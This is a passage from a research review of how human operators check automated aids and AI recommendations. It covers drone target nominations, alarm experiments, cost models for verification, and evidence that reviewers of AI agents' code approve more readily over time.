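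By contrast, when the aid prone to false alarms sounded while pilots were busy with the camera, they took 16 seconds on average to glance at the gauges, nearly as long as pilots who had received no alert. Pilots had only 30 seconds to catch a failure before a louder alarm signaled that they had missed it. Compared with pilots using the perfect aid, those using the aid prone to false alarms took about 19 seconds longer to respond but only 11.5 seconds longer to look at the gauges. Wickens and colleagues attribute the remaining 7.5 seconds to examining the gauges to make sure that the alert was true.

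That estimate is a rare attempt to time the check itself, but it is rough because the researchers subtracted group averages instead of timing individual checks. It suggests that these pilots were not accepting alerts blindly. However, they left alerts waiting and often missed the failure altogether.

In the same experiment, pilots with the perfect aid spent more time on the ground imagery than pilots with no aid, yet they found 82% of the camouflaged targets in quiet periods, compared with 89% for the unaided group. Pilots whose aid was prone to misses spent the least time on the imagery and found only 61%. The differences in detection fell short of conventional statistical significance, so the results suggest at most a loose link between time spent on the imagery and what pilots noticed in it. A gauge is also easier to check than a target nomination, because its reading is either in or out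 of range.

### Army operators and the missing count

*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment that comes closest to a real review of nominations. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 22 qualified Army drone operators, with about six years of experience on average, carried out an hour-long mission in the Army's own flight simulator for its Gray Eagle and Shadow drones. Their main job was to search for a high-value target in an area busy with civilians, and their second was to try out a new target identification system.

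The system reported enemy armoured personnel carriers and gave each one's location on the map grid. For half of the operators, 90% of its detections were right, and for the other half, 70% were. Their instructions were to verify that each vehicle was there and report whether it was before the alert disappeared. The operators controlled the drone's sensors while others managed the aircraft. They could therefore check a detection by pointing the camera at the location to see what was there at that moment, rather than only looking at the frame in which the software had found the object.

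The researchers filmed the operators, captured their screens and calibrated eye-tracking cameras before each mission. They planned to count, for example, how many times an operator clicked on a suggested target. But the results section reports only questionnaires, so the study doesn't show how often these operators verified a nomination, or whether those with the 70% system verified more.

In the questionnaires, the groups did not differ on two standard trust scales. Operators with the 90% system agreed more strongly with one statement about believing the system over themselves when uncertain, and the gap was widest among the most tired. But this evidence is weak, because dividing 22 people by both system accuracy and fatigue leaves only a handful in each group. Pandemic restrictions prevented the researchers from recruiting the 34 operators they had planned. Most operators began the study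 at about six in the evening, after a duty day of more than 12 hours.

The missing count matters because so few studies use serving operators. A simple tally would have shown whether trained operators with explicit orders to verify each alert do so during an hour of competing work. It would have needed careful interpretation, because an operator might click on an alert only to clear it, or might steer the camera to the spot without clicking. Matching the camera's direction to each reported location would have been a better test.

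Recent studies have improved more in how they measure looking than in how realistic their tasks are. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *RelEYEance* that researchers often judge reliance on an AI system by task results alone and may overlook whether users verify its messages. Their study, motivated by time-critical work such as drone monitoring, recorded people's eye movements while they monitored for events with AI assistance. Gaze patterns linked to verification distinguished people who relied on the AI's alarms appropriately from those who relied on them too much or too little. In a second study, their model could reliably detect both over-reliance and under-reliance while the person was still working. They suggest that a system could use such detection to warn the user.

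Other researchers still measure only the decision. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), the aid detects intrusions into drone systems and does not nominate targets. The researchers logged operators' judgements before and after they saw the aid's interface, and calculated how often they agreed with the aid or switched to its answer. They also distinguished good switches from bad ones, such as abandoning a correct first judgement for wrong advice. This improves on a plain agreement rate, but an operator who switches after studying the evidence still gets the same score as one who switches at once.

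No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to log whether people open the image behind a target nomination before accepting it. Schuler's 2024 drone simulation still comes closest, because its students had to leave another task to see the images. The students looked for a human figure in four accurate images, which is much easier than judging radar returns, as the Israeli analysts had to do. None of the students' decisions could put anyone in danger.

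## How does the aid's accuracy affect checking, and how much checking is worth its cost?

In simulated drone missions, people spent less time on the imagery when the aid was more accurate. Researchers have studied this relationship more often with simple alarms, in laboratory tasks such as running a chemical plant or a warehouse. Schuler pooled the results of 22 such studies.

### What 22 experiments found

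Schuler and a second researcher searched six digital libraries for experiments published between January 1996 and June 2021. An experiment qualified if it gave people an imperfect aid that made yes-or-no diagnoses, let them follow, ignore or check it, and gave them at least one other task at the same time. The publication also had to report how accurate the aid was and how people responded. Only 19 of 20,485 different records met these conditions, and the researchers found three more in the reference lists of those 19.

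Schuler then fitted straight lines to the average behaviour in each experimental condition. Blind reliance, the counterpart of blind compliance, is accepting the aid's silence without checking.

| Behaviour | Set against | Slope | Articles | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind compliance | PPV | +0.74 | 12 | 93 |
| Checking after an alarm | PPV | −0.52 | 3 | 21 |
| Blind reliance | NPV | +0.89 | 9 | 82 |
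| Checking after silence | NPV | −0.90 | 2 | 20 |

A slope of 0.74 means that when the PPV was ten percentage points higher, people blindly accepted about 7.4 percentage points more of the alarms. They also checked about 5.2 points fewer. Since an operator must accept an alarm blindly, reject it blindly or check it, blind rejection would have fallen by the remaining 2.2 points. When the aid stayed silent, the two slopes were almost equal and opposite, as if people replaced checking with blind reliance nearly one for one. These calculations are rough because the slopes come from different sets of studies.

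Checking seems to fall faster as NPV rises than as PPV rises, which would mean that an aid's misses worry people more than its false alarms. But the difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.08), and one slope is based on two articles and the other on three. The slopes for blind behaviour are better supported. *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, a smaller analysis of eight publications by Schuler and Yang, found similar values of 0.82 and 0.89, but it had no data on checking.

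The lines for checking and blind acceptance cross at a PPV of about 70% and an NPV of about 60%. Schuler takes this as a sign that people check appropriately, because an earlier review by Wickens and Dixon had found that aids less than about 70% reliable leave people worse off than working alone. But that review compared using an aid with having none, so the crossing points are poor evidence of how much people should check. Someone with an 80% reliable aid may do better than they would alone, and better still if they check it.

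Checking may not fall steadily as an aid becomes more accurate. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 80 students ran a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm flagged faulty products while they ordered supplies. Checking an alarm took about eight seconds away from ordering. Checking was the most common response at every positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are correct) from 10% to 70%, and fell significantly only at 90%. The researchers had expected the most checking at 50%, where an alarm leaves the most doubt, and the least at 10% and 90%. If people reviewing target nominations behave similarly, they might check about as much when an aid's PPV is 70% as when it is 30%, but much less when it reaches 90%.

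These researchers changed the PPV by changing how common faults were, while keeping the alarm's ability to detect them the same. The NPV therefore fell from 98% to 41% as the PPV rose from 10% to 90%, so it is hard to attribute the students' behaviour to the PPV alone. Schuler's reanalysis of an earlier drone experiment avoids this problem because threats were equally common with both of the aids tested. Sixty students each used a poorer and a better aid, and checked about 69% of alarms when the PPV was 54% and about 45% when it was 78%. All had received some information about the aids' accuracy.

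### When does a check pay for itself?

Suppose an operator will accept a nomination unless a check shows that it is wrong. Let L be the loss from accepting a false nomination, c the cost of a check, and q the chance that the check catches a false nomination. The expected losses are:

- without a check: (1 − PPV) × L
- with a check: c + (1 − PPV) × (1 − q) × L

Subtracting one from the other gives the break-even rule. A check is worthwhile when

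(1 − PPV) × q × L > c

or, put another way, when PPV < 1 − c / (q × L). The loss and the cost have to be in the same units, and the cost includes whatever the operator neglects while checking.

An aid's accuracy alone cannot show that checking is a waste of time, because the value of checking also depends on the cost of accepting a false nomination. If each check costs 2 units (c = 2) and has an 80% chance of catching a false nomination (q = 0.8), and accepting one costs 100 units (L = 100), checking is worth its cost below a PPV of 97.5%. Among 1,000 nominations at a PPV of 95%, 50 are false and checks catch 40 of them, which saves 4,000 units at a cost of 2,000. At a PPV of 99%, checks catch only eight, which saves 800 units for the same cost. But if accepting a false nomination costs 10,000 units, catching those eight saves 80,000, and checking is worth its cost until the PPV reaches 99.975%.

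The rule leaves out several things that matter for targeting, including that operators sometimes reject correct nominations, as some of Warden and colleagues' students did with correct cues. If checking leads an operator to reject 5% of correct nominations, at a loss of 50 each, the break-even PPV in the first example drops from 97.5% to about 94.5%.

A decoy or a blurred image can also fool both the operator and the aid. If developers remove the aid's obvious errors first, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that also fool the operator, and q will be lower. With a q of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the break-even PPV falls to 90%. That would be a reason to stop re-examining the same image, but it could also be a reason to check an independent source.

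The rule also treats a check as a single act, whereas an operator can glance at an image or study it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long a person should spend checking a document drafted by AI. The model assumes that the chance of still having missed an error shrinks exponentially with time, an idea from the theory of searching for hidden objects. If e is the share of drafts with an error, κ the average time needed to find an error that is there, and R the time needed to repair it, the best checking time is

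κ × ln(e / e₀), where e₀ = κ / (L − R)

and zero if e is below e₀. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and failing to catch it costs 600. The break-even error rate e₀ is then about 0.85%. A worker should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, and under one minute if 1% do.

Under these assumptions, errors get past a well-informed worker at the same rate, 0.85%, whether the aid is wrong 10% or 1% of the time. A more accurate aid saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, until the aid is so accurate that the worker should stop checking. The exact result depends on the assumed search curve, and nobody has shown that people examining radar images follow it. Still, it shows why a commander who buys a more accurate aid should not assume that fewer errors will get through.

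All these calculations also require the operator to know the PPV. Lijo calculates that a worker would need to check roughly 3 / e₀ drafts, or 352 in the example, and find no errors to be 95% confident that checking is no longer worthwhile. By the same arithmetic, the nomination example with a loss of 10,000 would require about 12,000 consecutive correct nominations. That record would be much less useful in a place where targets were rarer.

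Underestimating an aid's error rate also does more harm than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, when errors are common enough that checking is clearly worthwhile, a worker who thinks they are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the later effects of missed errors. A worker who thinks they are ten times more common loses about seven minutes. Lijo tested overtrust on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when given an error rate ten times too low, and in none when given the true rate.

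### An experiment in which checking never paid

When an aid is usually wrong, an operator can also reject its alarms without looking. Schuler includes this option in an optimal strategy credited to X. Jessie Yang, who supervised the dissertation. Let H be the points for reporting a real threat, N the points for correctly reporting none, F the penalty for a false report, M the penalty for a missed threat, and C the cost of looking. After an alarm, the expected points are:

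- looking first: PPV × H + (1 − PPV) × N − C
- reporting a threat blindly: PPV × H − (1 − PPV) × F
- ignoring the alarm blindly: (1 − PPV) × N − PPV × M

Looking is best when

C / (H + M) < PPV < 1 − C / (N + F)

The upper limit comes from the break-even rule, applied to a check that never fails. Below the lower limit, alarms are so often false that the operator may as well ignore them. If H, N, F and M are equal and a look costs half as much as each, the operator should look when the PPV is between 25% and 75%.

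Schuler applied this to the simulated drone mission, in which a correct decision about a threat earned up to five points, a wrong one carried no penalty, and looking at the images lost an estimated 3.97 tracking points. With these values, looking would raise the expected score only if the PPV were both above 79.4% and below 20.6%, which is impossible. A student who looked could be sure of the five points but lost nearly four, leaving about one, while guessing on an alarm that was right half the time would earn 2.5 on average.

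The best strategy was therefore never to look, and to report every alarm if the PPV was above 50% and ignore every alarm if it was below. The estimated cost of looking is rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value, because even in the group where looking was most useful, it could gain at most 2.3 points per alarm over the best response without looking.

Schuler assigned 25 students to each of five groups. In every group, the aid caught 80% of threats and gave false alarms on 40% of the other trials, but the number of threats varied from 10 to 50 in 100 trials, so the PPV ranged from 18% to 67%. Nobody told the students these figures, so they had to learn from feedback after each trial. They could earn a bonus of up to $10 for a good score. The table compares their responses to alarms in the first 25 trials with those in the last 25.

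| PPV | Best response | Looked | Reported blindly | Ignored blindly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Ignore | 66% → 59% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% |
| 33% | Ignore | 63% → 54% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% |
| 46% | Ignore | 85% → 65% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% |
| 57% | Report | 65% → 40% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% |
| 67% | Report | 65% → 44% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% |

Averaged over the five groups, students gave the best response to about 15% of alarms at the start and 35% at the end, when they were still checking 40% to 65% of alarms. The group with a PPV of 46% mostly moved towards reporting alarms without checking them. It should have ignored them instead, though the two responses earned nearly the same.

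Accuracy affected checking less here than the pooled slope suggests. A slope of −0.52 implies that checking falls by about 25 percentage points as PPV rises from 18% to 67%. The groups at those two PPVs differed by one point in the first quarter of the session and 15 in the last, and the overall effect of PPV on looking was not statistically significant.

The group with a PPV of 46% looked most often. Schuler suggests that these students may have been uncertain about an aid whose alarms were right about half the time, but a better explanation may be that the group happened to include more people who like to check everything. In the first 25 trials, before the students had much experience of the aid, 18 of the 25 in this group were already looking after at least 90% of alarms, compared with 9 to 11 in the other groups. Seventeen looked just as regularly after the aid reported no threat, although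 those reports were right 87% of the time.

Individual students also changed strategies over the session. Each quarter had 11 to 15 alarms, so a student who responded the same way to at least 90% of them could make about one exception.

| Students, out of 125, who did this at least 90% of the time | Trials 1–25 | Trials 26–50 | Trials 51–75 | Trials 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked after an alarm | 59 | 53 | 50 | 45 |
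| Gave the best blind response to an alarm | 5 | 14 | 19 | 24 |
| Accepted silence without looking | 12 | 27 | 36 | 45 |

By the end, more than a third of the students were still checking nearly every alarm at a loss, while about a fifth had adopted the best strategy. An average checking rate of about 50% therefore described few of them.

Scores rose in every group by 41 to 50 points, out of a possible 375 per quarter, and nearly all of the gain came from tracking. Practice at tracking probably accounts for some of it. Among students whose aid had a PPV of 57%, correct decisions about threats fell from 78% to 70% after alarms and from 84% to 76% after silence, but these students gained more points from tracking than they lost on threats.

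The two groups with the lowest PPVs scored best overall, and Schuler links this to their better strategies. But students lost points for slow decisions only when there was a threat to report, and threats were rarer in those groups, so the scoring favoured them whatever their strategies.

### Complacency or sensible economy?

Schuler's students checked less over time and earned more, so it would be odd to call them complacent. Most of them checked too much by Moray and Inagaki's standard of a well-calibrated operator.

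The same may be true of some students in the chemical plant. Students whose alarms had a PPV of 10% could have ignored every alarm and been right 90% of the time. By checking most alarms, they were right 98% of the time, which gained them about 13 points per session block under the experiment's scoring. But in the conditions with PPVs of 50% or less, students completed about 14 fewer orders, worth 21 points, than students in a similar experiment who had no way to check. With a PPV of 30%, the better decisions were worth about 47 points, so checking probably gained more points than it lost. These figures are rough because they compare different students and use an average for the points lost.

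But Manzey and colleagues also found a pattern that is hard to explain as economizing on checks. After an alarm, students made the correct decision 98% of the time when the PPV was 10%, but only 82% of the time when it was 70% and 87% when it was 90%. In the 90% group, a student who simply obeyed every alarm would have been right 90% of the time. Checks always revealed the truth, so students in this group must have made some of their errors by ignoring genuine alarms without checking them.

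Following an alarm with a PPV of 90% carries the same 10% risk of error as ignoring one with a PPV of 10%, and the scoring penalized false alarms and misses equally. Yet students accepted this risk when it came from following the alarm and avoided it when it came from ignoring the alarm. The researchers suggest that people may find an error more forgivable when they followed the aid than when they went against it. For target nominations, this tendency could be dangerous because an error made by following the aid may mean attacking a civilian.

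Researchers can also disagree about complacency because some measure the share of errors that reviewers catch and others measure how many errors get through. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the wrong nominations from an aid with a PPV of 70%. Of every 100 nominations, 30 are wrong and six of those get through. With a better aid, whose PPV is 95%, reviewers check much less and catch only 20% of the errors. Five nominations are now wrong and four get through, so fewer errors get through even though reviewers catch a much smaller share of them. If the better aid's PPV were only 90%, eight would get through, which is more than with the original aid. A study that reports only the share of planted errors people catch can't distinguish between the 95% and 90% cases.

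Not all models support checking a reliable aid less. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model of a flight simulation, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. Their operators had to watch an automated task for failures while doing other work. Deciding whether to check a nomination that has just arrived is a different task, so their result doesn't contradict the break-even rule, but it does show that the case for checking a reliable aid less depends on the task.

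An operator's rational decision to check less may still be bad for the organisation. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how carefully to verify an AI system's output by weighing the effort against the chance of catching an error and what catching it is worth to them. This resembles the break-even rule, but the worker counts only their own effort and benefits. If an undetected error harms the worker less than it harms the institution, the worker will rationally check too little, even without any bias or mistaken belief about the AI.

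In the nomination example, an analyst who personally loses only 100 from a false nomination would stop checking at a PPV of 97.5%, but the armed force, which loses 10,000, would want checks to continue beyond 99.9%. Huang and colleagues also find that workers with almost the same ability to spot errors can behave very differently, because a small difference can lead one to verify and another not to verify at all. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) similarly argues that if working out the answer is tiring enough, a person may rationally defer to an AI system even when their own answer would be more accurate.

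Changing the stakes while keeping the aid's accuracy the same could distinguish economy from complacency, because an economical operator should check more when errors have worse consequences. Schuler used the same points for everyone, so the experiment could not test this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to software systems, describes a study in which people examined AI output more when checking was easier or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. In further experiments with the chemical plant, nearly doubling the time per check reduced checking only slightly, while adding another task reduced it more. People seem to respond to the effort of checking and to the stakes, but that doesn't show that they check the right amount.

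### Does trust carry the effect?

If people check a good aid less because they trust it more, changing their trust should change their behaviour. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, tested part of this idea with 32 people supervising a simulated swarm of drones. The swarm recommended whether to collect possible targets, and the researchers varied how reliable its recommendations were. These were foraging missions, so no targets were attacked.

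The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, and found that trust significantly mediated the effect of reliability on reliance. More reliable recommendations went with higher trust, and higher trust went with accepting recommendations more often. People correctly accepted more of the reliable swarm's recommendations but correctly rejected fewer. The drop in correct rejections is worrying if people accepted a larger share of the wrong recommendations, but the number would also fall because a more reliable swarm makes fewer wrong recommendations.

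Reliability had no significant effect on response time, so there is no sign that people decided faster with the more reliable swarm. Hussein and colleagues measured acceptance, not whether people consulted the drones' data, so their results can't show that trust reduced checking. The mediation result is also weaker evidence of cause than the effect of reliability itself, because the researchers controlled the swarm's reliability but not how much people trusted it. Something else that reliability changed could have affected both trust and acceptance.

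Trust is also consistent with either side of the dispute. A trust rating might be little more than a person's estimate of the aid's PPV, in which case it could be sensible to trust a better aid more and check it less. Trust becomes a problem if it rises faster than accuracy or stays high after accuracy falls. In Schuler's experiment, students with better aids reported more trust. But checking fell over the session while trust held steady, so the students seem to have learned something else, perhaps how many tracking points they lost with each look.

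## Does checking decline as an aid proves reliable?

The students in Schuler's study checked fewer alarms at the end of the session than at the start, although their aids were often wrong and their trust did not grow. The familiar warning about automation concerns a different case, in which operators gradually stop checking an aid because it is consistently right. Testing this warning requires measuring whether the same people check the same aid less as its correct recommendations accumulate, rather than comparing people who have a good aid with people who have a poor one. The most detailed evidence comes from AutoCAMS, the life-support simulation, where the recommendations concern faulty valves and sensors, not targets.

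### Two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues explain the expected decline in checking as a feedback loop. When an aid gives correct advice, the operator trusts it more and puts less effort into checking. Because the advice is correct, skipping a check does no harm, which encourages the operator to skip another. They liken this to what Luedtke and Moebus call "learned carelessness".

The loop can run longer with a reliable aid. If an operator accepts ten recommendations in a row without checking them, the chance of making no error is about 35% when the aid is wrong 10% of the time, and about 90% when it is wrong 1% of the time.

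A second loop works in the opposite direction. When the aid fails, the operator trusts it less and checks more. Manzey and colleagues expected one failure to have a much stronger effect than one success, partly because Lee and Moray had found in 1992 that a single failure could considerably reduce trust.

If both loops govern checking, it should fall gradually while the advice is correct, rise sharply after a failure, and then decline again as correct advice accumulates.

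### Eighteen correct diagnoses in a row

In the first of two experiments, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to find and manage faults in the simulated system. The next day, each student worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Everyone worked without an aid in the first and last blocks. In the middle three blocks, 42 of the students had an aid, which diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it gave a wrong diagnosis. The researchers had told these students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

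Over the three blocks, students opened a significantly smaller share of the relevant readings, meaning all those that could help test a diagnosis. But they still opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, the ones that settle whether the diagnosis is right. Neither that share nor the time they took before ordering a repair changed significantly.

Manzey and colleagues call this an optimisation of information sampling, in which students learned which readings they needed and stopped opening the rest, saving effort without making their diagnoses worse. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the change was due to the aid. Students without an aid might also have opened fewer readings as they gained practice, and the researchers report these measures only for students who had one.

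The extra readings were also unnecessary only because each simulated fault had a known set of readings that settled the diagnosis. An analyst who learns to look only at the vehicle in the middle of each image may save time on hundreds of target nominations and then miss an ambulance parked beside one of the vehicles.

Students skipped some necessary steps, most often on the faults that were hardest to check. They completed 97.6% of the steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for those of medium complexity and 91.1% for the hardest, which required two interventions in the system as well as two readings. On the hardest faults, students whose aid carried out the whole repair completed significantly fewer steps than the others. Most of them opened the readings but tended to leave out the interventions. Manzey and colleagues think these students had become used to leaving control actions to the aid.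 They don't report that the gap widened from block to block, so the gap is not evidence that checking declined with experience.

### One failure at the start

The second experiment tested the loops more directly. Manzey and colleagues gave all 88 students the aid that carried out the whole repair, and divided them into four groups of 22. Two groups received five correct diagnoses in one 30-minute block, and the other two received 20 over four blocks. One group in each pair also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. All four groups received a wrong diagnosis at the end.

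The researchers compared checking over time in the two groups with 20 correct diagnoses. Students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not. The second group therefore skipped about three times as many necessary readings (8.0% against 2.6%). Neither group's checking changed significantly over the two hours.

Trust changed much more. It rose over the first three blocks among students who had seen no failure. It dropped sharply among those who had seen one, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the single wrong one. Even then, their trust did not reach the other group's level.

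Manzey and colleagues conclude that both loops influenced checking as well as trust. Their data support this for failures. Correct advice raised trust, but they did not find that the extra trust led students to check less. After the early failure, checking also stayed high while trust recovered, although it was expected to fall again.

The final wrong diagnosis shows how the groups differed when a check mattered.

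| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, after an early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

In total, nine of the 44 students who had seen no failure followed the wrong advice, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one. Manzey and colleagues found the difference significant, but that result depends on very few people. An exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.049. If one more student in the first group had caught the error, the p-value would have been about 0.09.

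The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Six of 44 students followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses, and five of 44 did so after 20. Among students who had seen no failure, the error was less common after the longer run, contrary to the warning about reliable aids. But the groups were small, and the overall results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 16 percentage points in the error rate after the longer run to a rise of about 11.

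Twenty correct diagnoses are also weak evidence that an aid is reliable. An aid that is wrong 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right. An aid would have to be wrong only 0.15% of the time to have the same chance of getting 2,000 in a row right. The students therefore had good reason to keep checking, and we can't tell what they would have done after thousands of correct cases. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they had to compress a process that usually takes months or years in real work into a few hours.

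The instructions may also have helped keep checking high. In an earlier report on the same experiment, Reichenbach and colleagues say they warned students to always cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it. Students who have just been warned in a laboratory may check more conscientiously than operators on an ordinary shift. Even so, Manzey and colleagues report that almost all the students who had not seen the aid fail neglected some part of the checking.

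### Watching automation that raises no alarm

In AutoCAMS, an alarm and a diagnosis prompt the operator to check. Much of the older evidence for complacency comes from a different task, in which automation runs in the background and people have to notice for themselves when it fails.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did the tracking and managed the fuel themselves, while automation monitored for system malfunctions. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant automation were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions that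 the automation had missed.

This experiment suggests that unchanging performance led people to monitor the automation less well. It is often taken to show that reliable automation makes people complacent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of high reliability, because some of the automation in the "constant" condition performed poorly throughout. The alternating automation also went through a period of poor performance every 20 minutes, which may have kept people alert, much as an early failure did in AutoCAMS.

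The researchers measured which failures people noticed but not where they looked, so poor detection may have had causes other than less looking. Bagheri and Jamieson reanalysed such data and found that people with constantly reliable automation monitored more efficiently as the session went on.

In a more recent experiment, *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) recorded the eye movements of 73 people as they supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants correctly identified the miss, and 67% identified the false alarm.

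The false alarm resembles a wrong nomination more closely than the miss does, because both the false alarm and the wrong nomination draw attention to something a person can examine. With the miss, participants had nothing to examine unless they were already watching the feed. Even so, a third of the participants failed to catch the false alarm.

Participants who caught the errors looked at the central sensor feed for longer and moved their eyes to it significantly more often. Those who caught the false alarm also had a more complex pattern of eye movements in the two minutes around it. Part of the difference may be a result of catching the error rather than what led to it, because the two-minute window was centred on the failure and someone who had just noticed something odd would look around more.

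All the participants in *Near-Perfect Automation* used equally reliable automation, and each saw only two errors. The experiment shows that many people miss rare failures, but it can't show that they had watched more closely at the beginning or would have caught more errors from a less reliable system.

### Failures that nobody notices

Participants' trust in the near-perfect automation fell when they detected its errors and rose when they did not. The second feedback loop, in which a failure leads the operator to start checking again, works only if the operator learns that the aid has failed. In AutoCAMS, a failure is hard to miss because the alarm stays red after a wrong repair order. A person who approves a wrong target nomination may get no such signal.

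In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people had repeated conversations with an adviser and then answered questions. They learned to rely more on good advisers than on bad ones only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an AI model that had always been wrong persuaded people as well as one that had always been right.

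The experiments measured persuasion, not whether people consulted other sources. But they suggest a serious problem with saying that an aid has "proved" reliable, because an operator who receives no feedback learns only that no errors have been discovered. The first loop could therefore reduce checking of a bad aid as well as a good one, as long as the bad aid's errors go unnoticed.

People may miss an aid's errors even when they put more effort into examining its output. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment with AI search engines, participants who saw references spent longer on their first task and clicked more. The researchers expected these participants to be more likely to notice invalid links, which would lower their trust, but found no significant effect on trust in the first answer or overall. Across nearly 37,000 responses, trust was also almost unrelated to effort.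 A one-point higher trust score went with only about 1.1 seconds less on the task and explained about 0.1% of the variation in time.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that passed the automated checks, and sometimes code that visibly failed them. Participants readily identified faulty code when it failed the checks, but when it passed they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some had tested the code only in general ways that could not have revealed the defect.

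Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users beforehand and heard descriptions of both feedback loops. One person had checked the system's work at first but later put in less effort: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another had resumed checking after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. These accounts make it more plausible that the loops occur outside the laboratory, but they rely on memory, and the researchers had asked participants to recall occasions when they had accepted output without careful evaluation. The interviews also did not establish how long the renewed checking lasted, whereas in AutoCAMS it lasted at least two hours.

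### What happens over weeks and months

Partially automated cars provide some of the few records of how people supervise automation over weeks of ordinary use. The driver must watch the road and take over when necessary, which is closer to monitoring than to reviewing a target recommendation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, lent ten volunteers a Volvo for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system controlled its speed and following distance and kept it in its lane. According to the institute's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, people at first drove about as attentively with the system as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel.

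Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, repeated the analysis with 29 drivers in three further groups. Analysts coded video of motorway driving for activities such as using a phone or eating, and for driving with both hands off the wheel. In two groups, drivers using the automation were more likely to do these things in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group did them often from the start.

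The third group's behaviour is hard to explain because several things had changed. Volvo had updated the software twice, and the training had shifted from the system's limits towards its benefits. The researchers also demonstrated the system before these drivers tried it. Reagan and colleagues (2025) suggest in a later journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, that extensive driving on roads where the automation works well may have made the drivers inattentive sooner. If so, the decline may have happened before the researchers could measure it.

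Checking can also be low from the start. In a test of several AI chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that users hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of references on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still high. The study did not measure whether checking changed over time, so these users may have been checking too little from the beginning.

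Evidence from software development covers longer periods, and the decision studied is more like reviewing a nomination. A coding agent proposes a change, and a person approves it, comments on it or asks for corrections.

Some experienced users stop approving an agent's actions one by one. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes an Anthropic study of how much freedom people give its coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Approving everything in advance comes close to blind acceptance, although users may still inspect the finished code.

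Anthropic describes the increase as a "steady accumulation of trust", but there are other explanations. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* mentions that experienced users set more ambitious tasks and that the product kept improving. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing from the start to let the agent work alone.

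*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and found no general decline in reviewing. The time they reported spending on reviewing and testing rose slightly between the two surveys, but neither change was significant. One developer recalled being much more cautious six months earlier and doing much more fact-checking, while another said they now spent more time asking whether code was correct and secure. These are developers' own impressions, and time spent reviewing may rise simply because AI produces more code to review.

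The most detailed field evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate*, in which Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed public records from the code-hosting site GitHub. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes proposed by AI agents, a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months, and split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

| | Early reviews | Late reviews |
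|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, first and second halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Requests for changes, first and last tenths | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review, first and last tenths | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median wait for a review, first and second halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change. When Yu and colleagues sorted reviews into tenths by experience, approval rose further, from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. The comparison of halves is more reliable, because the last tenth may come mostly from the busiest reviewers.

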